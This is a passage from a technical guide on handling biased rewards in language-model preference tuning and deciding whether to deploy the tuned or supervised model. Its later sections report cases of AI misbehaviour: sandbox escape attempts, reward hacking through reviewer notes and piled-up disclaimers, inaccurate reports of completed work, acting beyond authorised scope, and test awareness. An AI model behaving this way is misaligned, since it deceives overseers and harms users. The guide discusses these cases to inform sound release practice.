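| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 147, about nine times as many, adds the last tenth of the gain. The final row is an extrapolation far beyond the tested range.

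Both points depend heavily on the coefficients. If $b$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the peak comes at about 6 samples and break-even at 147, so the best setting for the first reward would give no net gain with the second. The team needs to find its own curve with the best-of-n rehearsal described earlier, and shouldn't assume that a small *n* is safe, since 19 samples were too many in Gans's example.

Best-of-n also gives up some potential quality, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-n suits a product with few requests or a team that needs a temporary improvement while it fixes the reward.

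### Averaging the two models' weights

A model's weights are just a long list of numbers, so a team can average those of the supervised and tuned models:

$$\theta_w=(1-w)\,\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}+w\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}$$

The average is the supervised model at $w=0$ and the tuned model at $w=1$. Making it requires no training, and the result takes no more compute to run than either original. The team can produce several versions in an afternoon and test each one.

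Averaging can produce a model better than both originals, as a simpler operation on their output probabilities shows. Suppose the team takes a weighted average of the two models' log probabilities for each answer. For the ideal tuned model, this gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{\,1-w}\;\pi_\lambda^{\,w}\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\;e^{w\lambda r}$$

which is the model that tuning would have produced at strength $w\lambda$. In Gans's example, the supervised model and the one tuned to λ = 120.9 both have a mean quality of 0.743. An equal mix corresponds to λ of about 60 and has a quality of 0.84. Simply sending half the requests to each model would leave quality at 0.743.

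Averaging weights has roughly this effect when the models are close enough for their log probabilities to change almost linearly between them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that averaging often works for models with a shared training history because they tend to be linked by a path along which performance stays good. Models trained from different starting points need their neurons matched first, since neurons in the same position may do different jobs. The formula also implies that if the reward made answers worse from the first step, applying it more weakly will still make them worse than the supervised model's.

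Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a released 3-billion-parameter model made in a similar way. After preference tuning, the model did well on most benchmarks but got worse on RULER, a test of long texts. The developers averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then combined that average (weight 0.9) with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well (weight 0.1). The combined model matched the raw pre-trained model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. However, the earlier checkpoint came from before supervised fine-tuning, and the developers traced the loss to a stage before preference tuning that taught the model to reason. SmolLM3 therefore shows that averaging can restore a lost ability in a released model, but it does not show that averaging a supervised and a tuned model removes a reward's bias.

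*PRISM* (2026) gives similar evidence from an earlier stage of training. Further training on short texts had cut an 8-billion-parameter model's score on long texts to 6.46. Retraining on long texts raised the score to between 36 and 38. Averaging the model with the original before retraining gave the best recovery.

Averaging checkpoints from a single pre-training run has had mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints. The averaged model was consistently stronger than any of the six. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), averaging slightly improved German performance and slightly worsened English, so the developers did not treat it as a clear gain.

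A test closer to this choice comes from *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), which describes a method for adjusting the strength of alignment when the model is used. GPT-style benchmarks such as MT-Bench score each model's first reply and its reply to a follow-up separately:

| Alignment strength | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 7.60 | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.14 | 7.48 |
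| 1.0 | 8.56 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 7.21 |
| 2.0 | 8.51 | 7.06 |

Half strength kept only 56% of the gain on first replies but gave the best second replies. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its 0.09-point lead over full strength could easily be due to chance. The fall at higher strengths is larger, and a team that tested only first replies would have missed it.

### Repairing the reward

All the options so far limit how far the team follows the biased reward. Repairing the reward lets the team tune further in a useful direction, but requires another tuning run and usually some new labels.

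The simplest repair subtracts a penalty for the known bias. Shinoda and colleagues took 0.001 points off the reward for every character in an answer. They also tried a more precise correction, which finds neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks features such as length or bold text and fixes each at its median value. This changed less than 2% of the neurons and required no retraining of the reward model. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO on labels from GRM, the smallest of their reward models:

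| Labels from | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| GRM | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| GRM with length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| GRM with neurons fixed | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 | 7.53 |

The length penalty made answers about 20% shorter than the untuned model's and may have removed useful content, since the raw win rate was 7 points lower than with ordinary GRM. Fixing the neurons improved all three scores but didn't shorten the answers, so it may have improved the labels without removing the incentive to write long answers.

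Combining several reward models can cancel their errors only if the errors differ. Three of the four reward signals in the edit tests described earlier differed from GPT-4 Turbo on exclamation marks, so a combination might be fairly neutral on them. But all four gave bold text higher scores, so their average would too.

New labels should include the tuned model's outputs, where the old reward is most likely to be wrong. Pairing them with the supervised model's answers trains the reward model to score the new habit lower. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 100 pairs were enough to create a bias towards lists. A few hundred well-chosen pairs might be enough to counter such a bias, but the experiment didn't test this.

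The labels also have to add information. Huang and colleagues tested several ways to update a reward model for summarisation without new human labels. Ordinary GRPO, which left the reward model unchanged, raised the win rate from the supervised model's 42.3% to 75.2%. The win rate was lower when they updated the reward model's final layer using its own scores as labels (67.0%) or trained it beforehand on an existing preference dataset (66.3%). Their full method, which also feeds the tuned model's internal activity into the reward model and keeps updating it during training, reached 81.0%. In a separate chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-controlled win rate was 22.9% before tuning, 28.4% with ordinary tuning and 34.5% with the full method.

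Some changes to the reward improve training without correcting any bias. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores several of the supervised model's answers to each prompt and subtracts their average score from the reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to one trained with ordinary PPO on helpfulness, by 58% to 35%. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer to a prompt, which leaves the ideal tuned model unchanged, so the improvement must come from how training proceeds. The change would have no effect with GRPO, which already subtracts a group average.

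If the tuned model leaves out answers, the reward can include a penalty for omitting them. When Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges, an invalid score earned −1, while even the worst valid score earned 0. Badly formed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%, but they did not run the same training without the penalty, so its separate effect is unclear. In the legal experiment, a penalty of more than about 2.1 points would have made even a bare "Answer: Yes" score higher than a typical late response with no answer. This would probably have brought the answers back, but they would have been no more accurate, because the reward still did not depend on whether they were right.

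### Where to restart training

After repairing the reward, the team can start again from the supervised model or continue from the damaged one. Suppose the first run used reward $r$ at strength λ, and the second uses the repaired reward $r'$ at strength λ′. If the second run starts from the damaged model and uses it as the reference, the ideal result is

$$\pi\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\;e^{\lambda r+\lambda' r'}$$

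Training further from the tuned model leaves the old reward in the exponent. If the team has corrected a length bias in the reward but the first run also taught the model to flatter, the flattery stays unless the new reward penalises it. Starting from the supervised model removes the $\lambda r$ term.

Heavy tuning can also make good answers too rare to recover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the KL penalty prevents the new model from ever producing it. Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem in practice. Gans's supervised model gives the good answer 49% of the time, but tuning it to λ = 1,000 would reduce that to about once in 20 million attempts. A second tuning run would then almost never sample that answer and so could not learn that it was good.

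However, a damaged model is sometimes the better place to start retraining. Retraining Gans's model from its break-even point with a perfect reward at λ′ = 10 brings quality to 0.898, compared with 0.886 for the same retraining from the supervised model. The biased reward helped by removing the fair answers before retraining began. This advantage depends on the new reward correcting every error that matters, which a team can rarely be sure of.

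Experiments have not settled whether, after repairing a bad reward, it is better to continue from the tuned model or restart from the supervised one. Ackermann and colleagues found that periodically resetting the KL reference to the current model gave better summaries than keeping the original reference. Moving away from the supervised model can therefore help, even though the ideal formula implies that resets let a reward's errors accumulate. But their experiments did not start from a model that a bad reward had already damaged, or compare continuing with restarting. Restarting is the safer default because tuning usually takes little compute compared with pre-training, and because any difference between the new tuned model and the supervised one then comes from the repaired reward.

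### Sending prompts to different models

If the tuned model is better at some tasks and worse at others, the team can keep both models and choose between them for each request. Lambert notes that preference tuning can improve chat while making maths and coding worse. He also cites Tülu 3, where it improved all three, so the team should test its own models before assuming a trade-off.

Suppose 70% of requests are chat, where the tuned model is 6 points better than the supervised one, and 30% are coding, where it is 8 points worse. Using the tuned model for everything gains 1.8 points on average over the supervised model. A perfect router, which sends chat to the tuned model and coding to the supervised one, gains 4.2. A router that routes 90% of each type correctly gains about 3.5, and one that routes less than about 64% of each type correctly is worse than using the tuned model alone.

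The main drawback of routing is having to run two models. If tuning trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, the developer can keep one copy of the supervised model and add the adapter when needed. Otherwise the weights take up twice as much memory, and the developer has to test and maintain both models as well as the router.

Little published evidence seems to exist on routing prompts between a supervised model and its tuned version, so a team would have to rely on its own tests. It should confirm on new prompts that each model is better at the tasks it will receive, because a model may score higher on a small group of prompts by chance. It should also test whole conversations, because a user may start with a coding question and then ask for personal advice. Switching models halfway could change the tone, while staying with the first could leave the user with the model that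 is worse at giving advice.

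## Deciding which model to deploy

A team should release the tuned model only if tests show that it is not meaningfully worse than the supervised model and does not add serious faults. Before testing, the team decides how large a drop in performance it would accept and which faults would stop a release. If the tuned model doesn't pass, the team releases the supervised model instead, as long as that model is fit to release.

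### The decision rule

The *non-inferiority margin* is how far below 50% the team will let the reward-tuned model's win rate against the supervised model fall. A margin of 3 points, for example, allows a win rate as low as 47%. A *blocking defect* is a fault, such as dangerous medical advice or a false report of completed work, that is serious enough to stop a release however good the other answers are. For each one, the team sets the largest increase it will tolerate.

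The tuned model passes on quality if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is above the limit:

$$\hat p-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}\;>\;0.5-m$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured win rate over $n$ untied pairs and $m$ is the margin. The tuned model passes the test for a blocking defect if the upper end of the interval for the increase is below the tolerated increase. An inconclusive result therefore counts against the tuned model. The tuned model must pass every test, so adding tests doesn't make a mistaken release more likely, but it does make the team more likely to reject a good model.

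The supervised model is the default unless tests show that the tuned model is better, because biased judges and the choice of the best-scoring checkpoint both tend to inflate the tuned model's results. Wrongly rejecting the tuned model is also usually easier to correct than releasing a worse model to users, because the team can repair the reward and test again.

Setting the limits in advance matters because people who have spent weeks on a model can usually find a reason to accept it. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided how to weigh good A/B results against its testers' doubts only after it had both.

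A list of defects written in advance can still omit something important. In one experiment, Claude developed methods for reducing alignment failures, and the researchers rejected a method only if it damaged capabilities from a limited set they had chosen beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged other capabilities. If readers find a serious new defect, the team should add it to the list and test for it on new prompts, but it should not remove a defect after seeing the results.

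### Choosing the margin

A lower win rate is worth accepting only if the tuned model is better in some other way. Medical researchers run non-inferiority trials when a new drug is cheaper or has milder side effects, so it only has to be nearly as effective as the old one. Similarly, a tuned model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably might justify a margin of 3 points, which allows a win rate as low as 47%. At that rate, 6 more people in every 100 would get a worse answer than would get a better one. A tuned model with no other advantage should have a margin of zero, which means it has to show that it is better.

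The margin has a large effect on how much testing the team needs. These are the untied pairs required for an 80% chance of passing:

| True win rate | Margin of 0 | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | not achievable | 2,180 | 785 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 785 | 400 |
| 55% | 785 | 307 | 196 |

A team should base the margin on the loss its users could tolerate, and then check whether its budget covers the test. A wider margin makes the test cheaper, but a team with a small budget should not choose one for that reason.

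Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive releases wins 47% of comparisons with the one before. If the differences add up in log odds, as they do in a reward model, the tenth would win about 23% of comparisons with the original. The team should therefore keep comparing new candidates with the original supervised model as well as with the current release.

When the two models are good at different tasks, the team also has to decide how much weight to give each task before it knows which checkpoint would benefit. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, put maths and coding ahead of chat, but another team could reasonably prefer the opposite.

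### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) formalises a similar rule for reinforcement learning. It describes an algorithm that returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is a policy for choosing tokens. The user sets a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the chance that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. In the paper's experiments, the minimum was the initial policy's estimated performance and δ was 5%, so the algorithm could return a new policy only if the lower confidence bound on its performance was at least as high as that estimate.

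The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to search for one promising candidate, then tests it once on the rest. Testing two policies on the same data and returning either one that passes could double the error rate. To avoid candidates that look good only by chance, the algorithm can also limit how far they move from the initial policy. With a limit of 50%, if the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, a candidate can take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

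The guarantee requires a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The most cautious version never changed the policy with 50 recorded attempts, but found an improvement with 900. A version that estimated the bound by resampling the data needed as few as 50 attempts in some experiments, but its error rate can exceed δ for some kinds of data. Wrong acceptances were rare in the experiments, with none in two of the three test problems and a rate below 0.6% in Mountain Car.

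Thomas and colleagues estimated the new policy's performance without running it, by reweighting results from the old policy according to how much more likely the new one was to take the same actions. Their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), derives a lower bound on that performance from such data. The approach makes sense when trying a bad policy would be dangerous, but it would work badly for a heavily tuned language model. At a KL divergence of 14 nats, a typical answer from the tuned model is about 1.2 million times less likely under the supervised model, so the supervised model's answers contain almost no information about the tuned one.

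A language-model team can generate new answers offline and have people judge them. It can still use the rest of the method by choosing one candidate, testing it on fresh data and requiring a lower bound. Comparing the two models on the same prompts also avoids a weakness in the original experiments, where the test used an estimated baseline as if it were exact.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas's correction, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017), changed this bound to $k\delta$. With ten rounds and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is 50%. A team that keeps adjusting a model and retesting it until it passes could have a good chance of eventually releasing a bad one. If the team expects up to ten attempts, it can set $\delta$ to 0.5% for each,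 and it should use new prompts every time.

### When a better model has more serious defects

In an invented example, the tuned model wins 336 of 600 untied pairs, or 56%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 60%. Readers find serious defects in 3 of the supervised model's 600 answers and 15 of the tuned model's. If the two models were equally prone to these defects, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

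Suppose the team had set a margin of zero and a limit of 1 percentage point on the increase in serious defects. The tuned model passes on quality, because 52% is above 50%. But the defect rate rose by 2 points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 3.4, so the model fails and the team keeps the supervised one.

A team that hadn't set a limit could compare costs instead. Let $v$ be the value of giving someone the answer they prefer and $c$ the cost of a serious defect. Replacing the supervised model with the tuned one improves 336 answers, worsens 264 and adds 12 serious defects, so the net benefit is

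$$(336-264)\,v-(15-3)\,c=72v-12c$$

This is positive only if $c$ is less than 6 times $v$. If a serious defect does more harm than that, the supervised model is the better choice. The calculation assumes that a win and a loss matter equally. It also counts $c$ in addition to the value lost when a defective answer loses its comparison.

Both the win rate and the defect counts are uncertain, so the threshold of 6 is too. If the two sets of results are roughly independent and normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 21. With only three defects in one group, even that range is approximate. The interval narrows slowly as the team collects more pairs, assuming the same win rate and defect rates:

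| Untied pairs | 95% interval for the threshold |
|---|---|
| 200 | any positive value |
| 600 | 1.8 to 21 |
| 2,400 | 3.7 to 10 |
| 9,600 | 4.7 to 7.6 |

With 600 pairs, the team can confidently keep the supervised model if a serious defect does more than 21 times as much harm as a preferred answer does good. It can confidently release the tuned model if that ratio is below 1.8. Between those values, the team can't tell from the evidence which model to deploy.

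A rough value for the ratio is often enough. A wrong drug dose could put someone in hospital, whereas a preferred answer may be only slightly clearer, so the ratio for dosing errors would be far above 21. The ratio for a broken table that the user can fix in a few seconds might be 2 or 3, and such a fault probably shouldn't be on the list of blocking defects.

The intervals don't account for bias in the judge. If the judge favoured the tuned model and its true win rate was 53%, the net gain would be 36 preferred answers instead of 72, and the threshold would fall from 6 to 3. An intermediate checkpoint could also change the choice. If it won 54% of its comparisons with the supervised model and had 5 serious defects, its threshold would be 24.

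### The case against a strict rule

Keeping the supervised model also means giving up the answers that tuning would improve. At InstructGPT's win rate of about 73%, tuning would make about 730,000 of every million answers better and 270,000 worse, a net gain of roughly 460,000. Users could therefore lose a lot from a month's delay, even if nobody complains because they haven't seen the tuned model.

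The supervised model may also be less safe, particularly if the developer does most of its safety training in the reward stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes evidence that further training can make a model either more or less safe. In simulations, the Claude model mentioned earlier, which researchers trained on flawed, automatically scored tasks, tried to break out of its restricted computing environment and attack other systems. It had behaved less badly before this training. But the researchers also found that training designed to improve alignment could substantially reduce reward hacking. Deploying a model from before such training would lose that benefit.

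The supervised model needs its own absolute limits. If it gives dangerous advice on 5% of medical questions, the team shouldn't release it just because the reward-tuned model failed a test. When neither model is acceptable, the team can keep an existing product on its current release or delay the launch of a new product.

Small tests also reject many real improvements. If the true win rate is 55% and the margin is zero, the tuned model has about a 69% chance of passing a test with 600 pairs, but only about 30% with 200. Tests for blocking defects need even more data. Suppose both models have a defect in 1% of answers and the limit on the increase is 1 percentage point. With 600 answers from each model, the tuned model would fail about 59% of the time even though it is no worse. An 80% chance of passing would take about 1,550 answers from each. With five such defects and independent results,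 the chance of passing all five tests at that size would still be only about 33%.

Measuring rare defects takes many ordinary prompts, so it helps to write prompts that provoke them. If these prompts produce a defect in 20% of each model's answers, and the team sets the limit on the difference between the models at 10 percentage points, about 250 prompts are enough. It also helps to keep the list of defects that block deployment short. Less serious faults can go into the cost calculation.

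The confidence a team requires should depend on how harmful a mistaken release is compared with a mistaken rejection. If they are equally harmful, the team should choose the model that is more likely to be better. Using the lower end of a 95% interval means requiring 97.5% confidence, which makes sense when a mistaken release is about 39 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection. If it is only 4 times as harmful, 80% confidence is enough. With 200 pairs and a true win rate of 55%, lowering the requirement to 80% raises the chance of passing from about 30% to 72%. It also raises an equally good model's chance of passing from 2.5% to 20%, but releasing that model does little harm.

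An 80% confidence level for general quality is reasonable if the product is low-risk and the team can restore it within minutes. A strict standard is much easier to justify for blocking defects, where a mistaken release could seriously hurt someone. Either way, the team should choose the confidence level before testing.

### Release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers rarely publish a comparison between a released model and its supervised starting point, but they have described what they recently decided to do when a newer model was worse in some respects.

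In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again. Anthropic was choosing which checkpoint to keep training rather than which model to release, and it lost fairly little work because the researchers noticed the problem early and had a suitable checkpoint.

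The person who wants to release a model should not be able to dismiss a failed test on their own, because they could mistake a blocking defect for a false alarm. Human reviewers at Anthropic made this mistake with training environments, and some flawed ones stayed in use because the reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each flagged environment only after fixing it.

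OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the choice between two finished models. The company planned to release this update to GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when tasks become difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on communicating what it had done.

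OpenAI therefore treated these faults as outweighing an improvement elsewhere, much as a list of blocking defects would. However, the comparison was with an earlier release, not a supervised model, and neither Rai nor Mint attributes the faults to a biased reward. OpenAI still introduced other models, releasing the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores less reassuring.

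GPT-6.1 Astra was held back partly because it communicated poorly about completed work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of this communication, though its fault may be milder or rarer than GPT-6.1 Astra's. Jain's remarks describe the release standard without numbers, so outsiders can't tell from them whether both models faced the same one. A numerical limit written in advance, such as an increase of no more than 2 points in misleading reports, would make that possible to check.

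### Staged release and rollback

Testing before release can miss severe problems. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Even a tuned model that passes every test should therefore go to a small share of users first.

Before giving users a new model, a team can run it on recorded tasks in a simulation. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI then began releasing Astra to the public in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It had planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. A team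 can similarly limit a new model to lower-risk tasks and fewer users.

For an ordinary product, the team might give the tuned model to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%. It should choose these users at random and keep some users on the supervised model throughout, because requests change over time. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if future conditions differ from those in the data. If exam season brings harder questions, both groups will probably see more errors, but comparing them will still show the model's effect.

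Each stage should last long enough for important defects to appear. In a product with a million conversations a day, 1% of users would have about 30,000 conversations in three days, enough for a 95% chance that a defect affecting one conversation in 10,000 will occur at least once. To notice the defect, the team needs automated monitoring as well as a random sample for people to read. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in public deployment for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

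A rollback trigger is a result that makes the team restore the earlier model without further debate. Suppose the supervised model has a serious defect in 0.5% of conversations and the team reads 400 of the tuned model's conversations each day. If the tuned model is no worse, readers should find about 2 defects a day. The team could roll back whenever they find 7 or more, which would happen by chance on about one day in 220 if the defect rate were still 0.5%. If the true rate were 2.5%, as in the invented example, they would find at least 7 on about 87% of days. At two minutes per conversation, the reading takes about 13 hours, or a working day for two people.

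User ratings make a poor trigger if they were part of the reward. Complaints, corrections and independent reviews are more useful. For defects that should never happen, a single confirmed case can be the trigger.

The response also has to be fast. During an OpenAI training run in September 2026, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but that the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day. A team should keep the supervised model ready to run, with the system prompt and settings used in testing, and practise the switch before release. Someone on duty should be authorized to switch models without a meeting.

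Rolling back doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as a deleted file or a decision based on bad advice. In the 1% stage above, a defect that affects one conversation in 10,000 would still reach about one person a day. If that is unacceptable, the team has to test for the defect before any user uses the model.

A short checklist for the decision:

1. Save the supervised model and its settings, and check that it is fit to release.
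2. Write down the margin, the blocking defects, the required confidence and the weight of each task before seeing results.
3. Choose one tuned candidate, using prompts that will not appear in the final test.
4. Compare it with the supervised model on new prompts, with independent judges and enough pairs to detect a loss larger than the margin.
5. Have people read both models' outputs without labels, and test any new defect they find.
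6. Release the candidate only if it passes every test. Otherwise keep the supervised model, or the current release if the supervised model is unfit.
7. Release in stages, keeping some users on the supervised model for comparison.
8. Set the rollback triggers, name the person who can act on them and practise the rollback.
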